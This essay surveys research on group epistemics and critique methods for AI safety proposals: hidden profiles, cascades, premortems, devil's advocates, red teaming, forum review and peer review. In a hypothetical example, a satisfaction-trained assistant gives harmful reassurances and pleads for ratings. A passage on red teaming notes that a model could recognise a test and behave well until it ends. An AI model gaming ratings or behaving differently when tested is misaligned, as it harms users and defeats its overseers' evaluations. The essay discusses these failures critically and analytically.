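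Researchers can leave out inconvenient evidence without being dishonest, because someone with a clear story to tell finds it easier to remember the parts that fit. The lecturer in *The psychology of experimental psychologists* used to cite three twin studies in talks to show that language disorders are largely genetic. A fourth study found something quite different. The lecturer had worked with its authors and knew the result well, but failed to mention it for a year or two and noticed only when writing a review of the subject. Stuart Russell may have dropped the rational human from short summaries of the off-switch game just as innocently.

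### Groups discuss what everyone already knows

Psychologists, economists and philosophers have proposed several explanations for how a group can overlook information that some of its members have. Laboratory experiments support two of the three described below, and the third comes mainly from computer simulations. None of this work involved AI safety researchers, so it applies to them only by analogy. The closest direct evidence is the study by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed how the AI safety community builds on its own forum posts but did not test any of these explanations.

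Suppose three engineers are choosing between two programs for monitoring an AI. The blue program has two advantages, and all three engineers know about both. The green program has three, but each engineer knows about only one, and no two know about the same one. Blue seems ahead to each engineer, two to one. If they pooled what they know, green would win three to two. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because no member of the group can identify the best choice alone.

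Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of students to choose among candidates for student body president. When every student had all the information, more than 80% of the groups chose the best candidate. When most of the best candidate's strengths were each known to only one member, fewer than a quarter did. The students could still have identified the best candidate by telling each other what they knew, but their discussions usually failed to bring that information out.

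Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose each engineer has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact only one of them knows has a 30% chance of coming up. A fact all three know comes up unless none of them mentions it, which gives it a chance of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The chance that all three of the green program's advantages come up is 0.3³, or less than 3%. With ten people in the room, a fact everyone knows would have a 97% chance of coming up, but a fact only one person knows would still have a 30% chance. Inviting more people therefore helps only if they bring new information and mention it.

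People also prefer to mention facts that support the choice they already favour. Here, all three engineers arrive favouring blue.

Groups might withhold information because their members want different things. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* tested this by paying group members so that they all had the same interests. The groups still chose the worse option most of the time. A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. Groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all knew everything. Whether they talked face to face or through a computer made no clear difference.

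These experiments resemble a meeting more than a forum. The students had limited time to talk, whereas a comment on LessWrong stays visible to later readers. Forum users can also look things up, and they choose which discussions to join, often because they know something about the subject. Private Google Docs are closer to the experiments. If five people each send the author a different criticism and cannot see the others' comments, each may think the proposal has one small problem. Only the author would see all five, and the author probably already favours the proposal. ARC avoided this problem in the ELK contest by posting counterexamples where every later entrant could see them.

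### When people copy earlier choices

People in a hidden profile fail to say what they know. In an information cascade, they have a good reason to act against it.

Suppose people take turns judging whether a safety proposal is sound, and both answers are equally likely at the start. Each person studies the proposal alone, forms an opinion that is right two times in three, and then announces a verdict. Everyone can hear the earlier verdicts, but not the reasons for them.

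Ann goes first and approves the proposal. Ben also approves. If Ben had privately thought it was flawed, the two opinions would have cancelled out, and we can assume that he would then have trusted his own. So Carla, who is next, can tell that Ann and Ben both formed a favourable opinion. Her own opinion is that the proposal is flawed. She can compare the two possibilities:

- If the proposal is sound, the chance of two favourable opinions followed by an unfavourable one is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27.
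- If it is flawed, the chance is 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/27.

The proposal is therefore twice as likely to be sound as flawed, and Carla sensibly approves it. But she would have approved it whatever she thought privately, so her verdict gives the next person, David, no new information. He is in the same position she was in, so he approves too, as does everyone after him.

If the proposal is flawed, Ann and Ben will both be wrong one time in nine. When they disagree, Carla and David in effect start again, and a group that continues like this will eventually settle on the wrong answer one time in five. That is better than one person's judgement, which is wrong one time in three, but a hundred approvals in the cascade can rest on the opinions of two people. If 101 people wrote down their opinions before hearing anyone else's, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

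In the 1990s the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran this game in a laboratory, with balls drawn from urns in place of opinions. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were possible, and some settled on the wrong answer. Outside the laboratory it is harder to tell whether people are following a cascade. Greenberg says only that the belief about β amyloid may be a cascade, and notes that many authors may never have heard of the contrary evidence. Authors who never had any doubts would just be uninformed, unlike Carla, who overrules her own.

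A cascade should be easy to break, because so little evidence supports it. If Carla explained her objection instead of just giving her verdict, David could examine it for himself. Forum readers have this advantage, because they can see a post's score and also read the comments to find out why others approved of it. The analogy to a cascade is closer when people hear only that an idea is popular or that a famous researcher endorses it. Greenberg warns, though, that medical claims can survive for years after someone contradicts them, and joining the majority may make it easier to publish papers and win grants. AI safety researchers who depend on a few donors may face a similar temptation.

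### When more communication does harm

Although hidden profiles and cascades both suggest that people should share more of what they know, the philosopher Kevin Zollman found a situation in which doing so can make a community less likely to reach the truth.

In Zollman's computer model, published in 2007, scientists choose between two treatments. They know that the old one works half the time. The new one is slightly better, but nobody knows this at the start. In each round, every scientist picks the treatment that currently looks better, tries it on a few patients, and shares the results with the colleagues they are connected to. Everyone then revises their opinion based on the results they have seen.

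If the new treatment does badly in its first few trials through bad luck, scientists who hear about the results will go back to the old one. They already know how well the old treatment works, so they learn nothing more from using it. If everyone gives up on the new treatment, nobody will collect the evidence that would show it was better.

In Zollman's simulations, communities of scientists with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more often right. When every scientist talks to every other, they all hear about a new treatment's unlucky early results at once and may all give up on it. When they are arranged in a ring and each talks only to two neighbours, the news spreads slowly, so someone on the far side may still be testing the treatment when its results improve.

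Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in 2017 with the paper *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* They varied the number of scientists in the model, the size of the trials, and how much better one treatment was than the other. Having fewer connections helped only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, small trials and two treatments that were almost equally good. Otherwise, well-connected communities were about as reliable and much faster.

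The size of the trials explains why. Suppose the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one works 55% of the time. A scientist who tries the new treatment on ten patients has a 26% chance of seeing fewer than five successes, which would make it look worse than the old one. With 1,000 patients, the chance of seeing fewer than 500 successes is less than one in a thousand. Large trials mislead so rarely that sharing their results quickly does little harm.

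Another model, from *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (Memon, West and O'Connor, 2025), deals with corrections directly. In it, people may hear a false claim and believe it, and may later hear that it is wrong. They share each piece of news only for a while, and they share the correction only with people who have already heard the claim, since nobody else would care. Some people never stop believing the claim because the correction stops circulating before it reaches them. A correction spreads further if it comes late, when more people have heard the claim and have a reason to talk about the correction.

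Memon and colleagues tested one consequence of this, that well-known papers should be easier to retract. They compared 5,256 retracted papers with others that had received as many citations up to the year of the retraction. The most cited papers lost the most citations, and they also tended to lose a larger share of the citations they would otherwise have received, though some differences between groups were small enough to be chance. But publicity does not always help. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) found that retracted papers with many news mentions gained more citations afterwards than papers with none, perhaps partly from critics.

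Critics still have good reason to object early. In Kühberger and colleagues' data, papers retracted within two years of publication received about 70% fewer citations than similar papers, while those retracted later received about 52% fewer. On a forum, unlike in the model, someone who opens a post can read the main objection in the comments before they come to believe the claim. The model fits better when an idea spreads by word of mouth. A correction to a famous proposal such as Musk's then has a fair chance of spreading, while a correction to an obscure one may reach hardly anyone who remembers the proposal.

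It is less clear how Zollman's result applies to AI safety. The field is fairly small, and experiments on today's models are weak evidence about much more capable ones, so it may well face the kind of hard problem where Rosenstock and colleagues found that fewer connections helped. But a sound counterexample differs from an unlucky trial because others can check the reasoning themselves. Once Barnes and Christiano had shown how to build an obfuscated argument, other researchers would only have lost time by hearing about it later.

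Zollman's warning seems more relevant to how researchers choose what to work on. If a close-knit community drops an approach after a few discouraging results, there may be nobody left to discover that a better version would have worked. The same could happen to a line of criticism. If everyone hears at once that the first experiments found no sign of a failure mode, they may all stop looking for it.

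## Premortems and red teams: what the experiments found

A team can also look for flaws in a plan before committing to it. In a premortem, everyone assumes the plan has already failed and writes down why. The team can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan, or a red team to find flaws in a plan or system. Psychologists have tested premortems and devil's advocates in experiments, most of them small, and AI companies now routinely use red teams. None of the experiments described here used an AI safety proposal, so they can only suggest how well these methods would work on one.

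### Klein's procedure and an invented proposal

The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the premortem with a short *Harvard Business Review* article, *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). He argues that many projects fail because people who know about a weakness are reluctant to mention it during planning. Someone who answers "What might go wrong?" can sound disloyal. In a premortem, the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed and to explain why, so people who point out a weakness are doing what the leader asked.

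An invented proposal shows how the procedure works. Suppose a company wants its AI assistant to do what people want, and plans to train it to maximize users' reported satisfaction. Users rate each conversation from one to five stars, and the training rewards high ratings. The company reasons that people know when something has helped them, so an AI that satisfies them must be doing what they want. The team would then follow Klein's steps:

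1. The leader briefs everyone on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Here, the leader might add that two years have passed and that the company did exactly what the plan said.
3. For a few minutes, everyone writes down alone every reason they can think of, including reasons they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round the room until they have recorded them all.
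5. The project manager later goes through the list, looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

In the third step, members of this team might write:

- A man with chest pain gave five stars to an answer that called it indigestion.
- Users rated their tax advice the same day, and the tax office found the mistakes a year later.
- Landlords loved the letters that the AI wrote to frighten their tenants, and the tenants had no chance to rate them.
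- The AI learned to plead for five stars.
- Managers' bonuses depended on the ratings, so nobody passed on complaints.

The manager could ask users for a second rating a year later and have doctors check a sample of the medical answers. The harm to tenants is harder to address, because users' ratings don't measure harm to other people, however carefully the company collects them. To fix that, the team would have to change the training goal.

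Klein's procedure does not require anyone to check that a suggested failure could happen, or that the manager's fix would prevent it. ARC's game between a builder and a breaker included both checks. A team could get some of the same benefit by holding a second premortem on the revised plan.

Klein supports the method with two stories. In the first, a team was preparing software to help military planners organize air campaigns. A member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting used the premortem to point out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had already written a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In the second, an executive suggested that a research project had "failed" because the team had no time to prepare a business case before a company review. Nobody had mentioned the deadline during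 the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

In both stories, somebody in the room already had the missing information, as in a hidden profile. The premortem seems well suited to that situation. It is less clear that it would help when nobody on the team knows enough to imagine the failure, such as a thief fooling ARC's diamond-guarding AI by exploiting an unknown fact about transistors.

### The 30% claim

Klein also writes that in 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". This is the only study his article mentions, and people who recommend premortems often repeat the figure.

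In *The premortem*, an online guide to the method, Collins describes a different result. By this account, Mitchell and her colleagues found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality, so they could not have shown that people identified the correct ones more often.

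A team that lists 30% more reasons why a plan might fail has not necessarily found more real dangers. Suppose it would normally list ten reasons, two of which are real dangers, and with a premortem it lists 13. If one of the three extra reasons is a real danger, the team has found three dangers instead of two. If all three are far-fetched, it has still found only two and has a longer list to work through.

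Longer lists may still be useful, since a team can only consider reasons that someone has written down and can discard the bad ones later. But Klein made a stronger claim, and other writers have copied his sentence. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) recommends premortems to designers of AI systems and includes both the figure and the word "correctly". *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) has almost the same passage without "correctly", and cites both the 1989 paper and Klein's article. It still describes a better ability to identify "the reasons for future outcomes", which most readers would take to mean the real reasons.

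The figure has changed even more in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, a guide from the Alliance for Decision Education, which promotes the teaching of decision-making. According to the guide, people who imagine that an event has already occurred have "a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes". This turns a 30% increase in correctly identifying reasons into a 30% chance of correctly identifying outcomes. Taken literally, it would make the method less accurate than a coin toss for predicting whether a project will succeed or fail.

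This resembles how later papers presented guesses about β amyloid as facts. People who wanted to help others find errors passed on a mistake that anyone could have noticed by comparing Klein's sentence with the original paper.

### Lower confidence and better plans

Several researchers have tested the premortem since Klein's article appeared. Most measured how confident people were in a plan, which is easy to do with a questionnaire.

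Collins describes an experiment that Klein published with Veinott and Wiggins in 2010. They asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, using different methods in five conditions. A premortem, in which students imagined that the plan had failed, reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most among those who had done the premortem.

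In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar result with 53 students and a much simpler plan. The students imagined an email from their university saying there might have been a security breach and they had five days to change their passwords. Those who imagined the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, those who did a premortem alone lost about as much confidence as those who did one in a group. This is mildly encouraging for someone who writes a safety proposal without a team, though an experiment this small could easily have missed a difference.

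Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Suppose a team thinks its plan has an 80% chance of working when the true chance is 50%, and a premortem leads the team to lower its estimate to 60%. The estimate is now more accurate, but the plan still has a 50% chance of failing. If the true chance had been 90%, the same exercise would have made the estimate worse.

The recovery in confidence is also hard to interpret. Students who suggested solutions may have improved the lockdown plan, or just felt better after dealing with the problems they had thought of. A company that fixed every satisfaction failure on its list might feel much safer while an unlisted one remained.

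People may also respond to a premortem by lowering their expectations and changing nothing else. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports three main studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. Participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set health goals, or solved anagrams. Some imagined that they had done badly and gave reasons, while others imagined doing well, imagined a result without being told whether it was good or bad, or skipped the exercise. They could then try to improve their results, for instance by doing research or revising a prediction.

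The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did it were no more likely to take the opportunity to improve. They also showed what Gandhi and colleagues call a self-serving bias, tending to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, instead of their own skill or effort.

The same bias could make a premortem on a safety proposal less useful. Members of the satisfaction team might write that a competitor rushed out a dangerous product, or that the government failed to regulate, and never question their own choice of goal. Klein quotes two such outside causes with approval: a chief executive retired, and a government agency changed its policies. Outside causes can be real failure modes, though. A Scientist AI that no company wants to use would not protect anyone. The studies also involved individuals predicting sports results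 or pursuing personal goals, and luck decides many basketball games. A leader worried about this bias could ask for at least one reason the proposal would fail even if everyone outside the company behaved well.

Two studies came closer to measuring whether premortems improve plans. Collins describes a 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. The participants worked in teams of four to six on a real historical problem, adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had exploded only on contact. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. An expert panel then scored the results without knowing which method each team had used.

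The premortem teams found significantly more risks that the panel considered both creative and plausible, and recommended better changes. They were also better at spotting the rare, serious problems that people had missed in the historical case. This is much stronger evidence than a count of reasons, because the researchers knew what had gone wrong, but it comes from one experiment with between 17 and 25 teams. The premortem teams may also have done better partly because people think of more when they write alone before talking. Keysor and colleagues cite an older review which found that groups brainstorming together produce fewer unique ideas than the same number of people working separately.

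The other study tested whether people carried out their plans more successfully. Teams drawn from 52 US Army cadets completed six timed field exercises, using a short version of the premortem for three and their usual way of checking a plan for the other three. According to *Premortem light*, a talk about the technique, teams using the premortem made better plans and fewer errors, were less likely to get stuck on one idea, and took no longer overall. Because every team used both methods, the result cannot be due to stronger teams happening to get the premortem.

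The evidence is less clear on whether premortems help because people imagine that the failure has already happened. In a comparison with 72 people, those who did a premortem on their group's engineering plan produced about as many reasons for failure and solutions as those who imagined a worst-case scenario. But in another comparison, with 82 people and a complicated plan they had not seen before, the premortem produced more reasons.

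People already knew how to judge the torpedo and the field exercises, and the cadets found out within minutes whether a plan had worked. A team planning to train a superintelligence would have neither advantage, so the results support using a premortem to find practical faults more than relying on it to find every way the AI could go wrong.

Even a successful premortem may help only the team that holds it. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used the method in government, worry that the results might leak to Congress or the press and weaken support for a strategy, or that participants might use the exercise to water the plan down. So they held their premortems "quietly in a trusted group and without a written record". Their caution is understandable, but without a record the next team with a similar plan has to find the same problems again, as it does when comments stay in a private Google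 Doc.

### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

In a premortem, everyone criticizes the plan for a few minutes. Other groups assign one person, a devil's advocate, to argue against the plan whatever they think of it. In dialectical inquiry, a related technique, the critic must also argue for an alternative.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of research on devil's advocates found that people who heard from one made better judgements than people who did not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Valacich and Schwenk report that in earlier research, devil's advocacy had also improved groups' performance compared with relying on unchallenged expert advice. This evidence suggests that a team with no critic would benefit from appointing one.

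The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an appointed critic could replace a person who really disagrees. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. In one version, the group knew that the advocate privately agreed with the position they argued for. In another, the group knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and in the third it did not know what the advocate thought. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, as measured by the number and quality of solutions people came up with.

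The first kind of devil's advocate also did worse, which is a little surprising because that person believed what they were saying. Apparently, knowing that the critic was sincere was not enough for the group when the critic was also playing an assigned part. In an earlier experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of more arguments for their original view. Appointing a critic could therefore make a group more attached to a bad plan, and its members might feel that they had already considered the other side.

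Nemeth offers an explanation in the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. Someone who truly disagrees makes others think harder about their own position, while it is difficult to have a real argument with someone who is pretending. Nemeth adds that even a mistaken dissenter can help, because a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people to disagree with it. In a LessWrong thread where every visible comment praises a proposal, a critic whose objection turns out to be wrong may still encourage a reader with a better one to post it.

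These findings are compatible with Schwenk's because most of the studies he reviewed compared a devil's advocate with no critic, whereas Nemeth and colleagues compared one with a sincere critic. A team could reasonably look for someone who disagrees and appoint a devil's advocate only if it cannot find anyone. De Dreu and Weingart also mention a 2002 study by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey in which teams made better decisions when their members disagreed before the discussion began.

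Groups may still prefer assigned dissent to sincere dissent. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Nemeth writes that people value the thinking that dissent produces but want it without the conflict and dislike that come with it. This could be a particular problem in AI safety, where colleagues are often friends or housemates. Someone who sincerely thinks a friend's research programme is hopeless has more to lose by saying so than someone assigned to argue it.

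Sincerity may matter less when everyone can check the criticism. Barnes and Christiano's dishonest debaters exposed a serious weakness in debate while defending answers they knew were wrong. ARC's breaker did not have to believe that a thief would rig a camera. A counterexample shows that a proposal can fail even if the critic who offers it is insincere. Nemeth and colleagues instead measured the ideas that dissent prompts in the people who hear it. A sincere critic would probably help most when a team has to judge something it cannot check step by step, such as whether people would use a Scientist AI instead of an agent.

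### Red teams for finished models

The "red" in "red teaming" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. During the Cold War, American analysts played the Soviet Union in simulations. Later, a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers and officials to question the assumptions behind a plan and consider other points of view.

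In AI, red teaming usually has a narrower meaning, in which people or other AI systems try to get a model to behave harmfully so that its developers can fix the problem. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 100 research papers and six exercises from the early years of the practice, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and two of Anthropic's Claude models. It found no agreement on what counted as red teaming, who should do it or what developers should report.

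All six exercises found harmful behaviour, and each seemed to reveal problems that more systematic tests had missed. None led the developers to withhold the model. They proposed various repairs, but often published too little for outsiders to tell whether the repairs had worked. Feffer and his co-authors concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", meaning precautions that reassure people without protecting them much.

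The six releases are weaker evidence than they may seem. The developers might have fixed the faults well enough to justify release. The researchers also relied on public reports, and a company that abandoned a model after testing it might never have published one. More generally, they noted that a company's own staff may be unwilling to recommend blocking a release, and that outsiders willing to recommend it usually have no power to stop one.

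A red team's findings also depend on its instructions. In some early exercises, people with 30 to 50 minutes for each task kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and from a request for any bad behaviour to a detailed description of one risk. In simulations, the researchers kept the attacking AI and the models under test the same and changed only the instructions, which significantly affected how often the attacks succeeded.

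They conclude that the organizers largely decide in advance which risks an exercise can reveal. If the satisfaction company asked its red team to look for insulting or illegal answers, the testers might never ask for a letter to a tenant. The company could then report a thorough search without having examined its most important failure mode.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a red team that finds no risks has not shown that the risks are low, because faults often escape detection when testers have limited access or resources. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security company's research lab, calculates how much a clean result does show. Suppose a model is either unsafe, giving harmful answers at a rate p, or acceptable, giving them at half that rate. If testers try n prompts and see no harm, they should multiply the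 odds that the model is unsafe by

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ.

The table applies this to a 520-prompt test, the size of a well-known public test set, for someone who initially thinks the two possibilities are equally likely.

| Rate of harmful answers if unsafe | Rate if acceptable | Chance that the model is unsafe after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 44% |
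| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 49.9% |

A clean result is therefore good evidence about common harms but almost no evidence about very rare ones, which could include the most catastrophic. Kaur points out that a test that better distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones can be much more informative than a larger test. If skilled testers would find harm in 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones, a single clean result would lower the probability that a model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. Those percentages are invented, and testers seldom know the real ones. The calculation for the fixed test also assumes that the prompts are roughly independent. They are not independent if the model recognizes the test and behaves well until it is over, because it could then pass any number of them.

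A red team examines one version of one model, but a safety proposal is a claim about every AI that people might build in a certain way, including AIs far more capable than any that exist. Even a perfect test of today's satisfaction-trained assistant would not show whether the proposal works for a superintelligence. A faulty model also doesn't prove that the proposal behind it is wrong, since the developers may have carried out the proposal badly, as may have happened with Grok.

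Suppose a red team discovers the reassuring answer about chest pain. The company trains the assistant to send anyone with chest pain to a doctor, and the assistant passes the next test. But the training still rewards answers that please people, so the assistant may reassure someone about a changing mole. A reviewer could have predicted both mistakes from the argument alone, because a rating records what the user believes about an answer, and the user may be wrong. The reviewer could not have predicted how often such mistakes would happen, or whether another part of the training would prevent them. Tests of the finished model can help answer those questions and can also reveal faults nobody would have guessed.

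Reviewers can object to a proposal's argument before anyone has paid for training. Majumdar and colleagues say that testing only what a company has already built misses the original purpose of red teaming. They recommend a premortem before development starts, followed by critical review at seven stages, from the first idea to the retirement of the system. At the first stage, reviewers would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, and what the system must never do. The paper includes no experiment showing that companies that follow these recommendations build safer systems. Majumdar and colleagues also warn that methods borrowed from cybersecurity may not transfer well to AI, whose behaviour is less predictable.

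## Forum reviews, a proposed code and a new journal

A premortem or a red team usually examines one plan, because the people behind it asked for criticism. An idea that spreads through a forum may never get that attention, since its author may not ask and nobody else has the job. Several groups have tried to make criticism of such work more regular by inviting volunteers, offering prizes or paying reviewers.

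### Looking back at old posts

Each year LessWrong asks its users to reconsider posts from an earlier year, when enough time has passed that people can often tell whether an idea led to anything useful. Users nominate posts and hold a preliminary vote to show which deserve the most attention. Volunteers then write reviews, which stay on the site for later readers, and a final vote ranks the posts.

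At the end of 2022, a member of the LessWrong team tried to use the site's annual review as a review process for alignment research, which many researchers had said the field needed. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021. The team member urged those researchers to review some of the posts, because people might base new work on the most popular ones for years. The team member also hoped to write a long review of the ELK report, partly to have something to link to when asked for an opinion of it.

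In a reply, one researcher whom the announcement had counted as a supporter agreed that a lot of alignment writing was confused, or stated its conclusions without arguing for them, but doubted that reviews would help. The researcher thought that forum commenters were not very good at engaging with details, and that most knew too little about machine learning to judge a technical paper. They would probably repeat familiar arguments about whether a line of research was worth doing.

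Another commenter suggested splitting each review into two parts, one about the importance of the work and one about its details. Academic reviewers concentrate on the details, but forum discussions are mostly about importance, which makes them poorly suited to finding failure modes. Two people could argue at length about whether AI safety via debate is a promising approach without noticing that an honest debater may be unable to find the false step in a long argument.

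The doubtful researcher also thought that reviewers would need better judgement than the authors to catch their errors. Someone replied that reviewers only need to make different mistakes. Suppose an author misses 20% of the flaws in a proposal and a less careful reviewer misses 40%. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 8%. If both learned the subject from the same posts, the reviewer may miss all the flaws the author missed. The researcher accepted the point about different mistakes but still predicted that reviewers would not catch much.

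This researcher had posted several technical reviews as comments in the previous six months, and also gave other authors feedback in private. Making the private feedback public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because strangers would need more explanation and the researcher would want to meet a higher standard. So a good objection may reach only the author, because a busy expert doesn't have time to prepare it for publication.

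The LessWrong team member thought that checking details was probably most useful soon after publication, and that some posts had already been checked in a private Google Doc. The team member also thought that looking back two years later was better for judging whether an approach had mattered. Nobody in the discussion had figures on how much the reviews helped. The doubtful researcher guessed that they were worth little to anyone except the authors, and wanted their value measured.

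### Offering prizes for criticism

In 2022, the effective altruism movement held a Criticism and Red Teaming Contest that invited anyone to challenge the movement's ideas or work. It received 341 entries, and the organizers awarded $120,000 to 31 of them.

One of the largest prizes went to Jennifer Lin for a review of "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra's long report forecasting when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra had released the report in 2020 as a draft in a set of Google Docs, and it had become one of the best-known forecasts in the field. A detailed outside review was therefore valuable, but it came about two years after people had started using the forecast.

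The contest let critics choose their own targets, which encouraged criticism of famous work more than of obscure proposals. The judges came from the movement and may have preferred criticism that they already half agreed with. Awarding a prize to an objection did not oblige anyone to answer it, and readers of the original work might not hear about it. The ELK contest dealt with that problem by making later entrants respond to counterexamples that ARC had already posted.

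### Whether peer review helps

Some commenters on the LessWrong announcement wanted something closer to academic peer review. One argued that peer review makes authors write more clearly, helps research groups use each other's results, catches some errors and picks out the most important work. This commenter doubted claims that alignment researchers already get enough feedback from colleagues. Criticism from someone with a different outlook is uncomfortable and takes effort to use, so researchers will tend to ask for less of it than they need.

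Others in the discussion thought that peer review was itself one of the things wrong with science. Some evidence supports them. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, list among its known problems that reviewers of the same paper often disagree and sometimes miss major errors. There is also little evidence overall that review improves papers. The bioinformatician Stephen Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, makes a more personal complaint, that a paper proposing a way to relieve overburdened reviewers had itself been in review for more than six months because a reviewer was unavailable or had stopped responding.

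King and Worthington then compared AI-written reviews with reviews by well-paid human experts, choosing human reviews that editors and authors considered unusually good. The AI reviews were better by every measure they could construct. Earlier comparisons had mixed results. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT about 119 articles at the medical journal *BMJ Open*. But two editors at a cardiology journal, who did not know which reviews came from AI, rated the AI ones higher on five of seven criteria.

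AAAI-26, a major AI conference, tried AI reviewers on a much larger scale, giving each of 22,977 papers one AI review alongside the human ones. According to a summary by the planners of the Alignment Journal, a new journal for the field, people surveyed afterwards rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine measures, and detecting technical errors was among the areas with the largest advantages. About 47% of reviewers said the AI had raised concerns that people would struggle to notice, while 49% said it had missed things people would catch. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation. The AI was weakest at judging whether a paper was new and important, and it also made trivial complaints.

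Forum commenters have nearly the opposite strengths to AI reviewers, so an AI review could usefully add to a comment thread. But conference reviewers get a finished paper with stated methods and results, while many informal proposals leave out the details that such a reviewer would check. An objection to an informal proposal may also depend on imagining a situation that its author never mentioned. Turner also thinks that AI can help authors improve a paper, but that an accountable editor and human reviewers whom the editor trusts are still needed to decide what to publish.

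### A code for safety research

Navaie, whose July 2026 paper supplied the list of Merton's norms, thinks the standards of ordinary peer review are too low for safety research. Most AI research aims to show that a system performs well on average, but alignment research has to show that a system will not do something terrible, even in the worst case and even if the system is trying to hide the problem. Navaie therefore proposes a code of eight principles for research that claims to advance alignment.

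Several of the proposed code's rules, such as releasing code and data or reporting failed experiments, are familiar from other sciences. Two others would deal more directly with lost objections. Anyone making a major safety claim would have to commission at least one independent team to try to break it. Researchers would also publish a critical report alongside the original paper, and the field would reward people for finding flaws. Under these rules, the engineers who proposed a program to monitor an AI's notes would have to pay outsiders to look for ways around it and publish the findings with the proposal.

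Journals, funders and laboratories could score a paper from 0 to 2 on each principle. In a trial on eight alignment papers, the scoring was fairly consistent, with an agreement of 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This shows that people can apply the code, but not that following it would make research more reliable. Navaie says that a good score would not certify any AI system as safe. A laboratory that adopted the code alone would also pay for checks that its competitors could skip.

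Navaie checked ten alignment papers against five simple criteria to see how far current research is from this standard.

| Criterion | Papers meeting it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Shares its materials openly | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 of 10 | 0–27.8% |
| Discusses remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 59.6–98.2% |
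| Reports its results completely | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |

Navaie concludes from the third row that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research. That may well be true, but ten papers are weak evidence for it. If a fifth of all alignment papers cited such a check, a random sample of ten would still contain none about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Navaie also coded the papers alone, so nobody knows whether another reader would have made the same decisions. A larger study of at least 30 papers, with two coders, is under way.

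The criterion is rather strict because a paper had to cite an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its own main claim. Other researchers usually check a claim after its publication, when the paper can no longer cite them. By this measure the original paper on debate would score zero, even though Barnes and Christiano later tested the idea thoroughly. Searching later papers for attempts to check each claim would better show how often claims are verified.

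The fourth row is more encouraging, since nearly all the papers described some limitations. Navaie calls this a low bar, because a paper needed only a limitations section that went beyond boilerplate. It still means that many known objections first appear in the paper, as they did with the off-switch game, and other people leave them out when they retell the result.

### The Alignment Journal

In 2018 the founders of the Alignment Forum chose a forum over a journal. Eight years later, another group decided that the field also needed a journal. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on 22 October that *The Alignment Journal* was open for submissions, which had previously been by invitation only. A copy of its home page from that day lists four papers under review and none as published.

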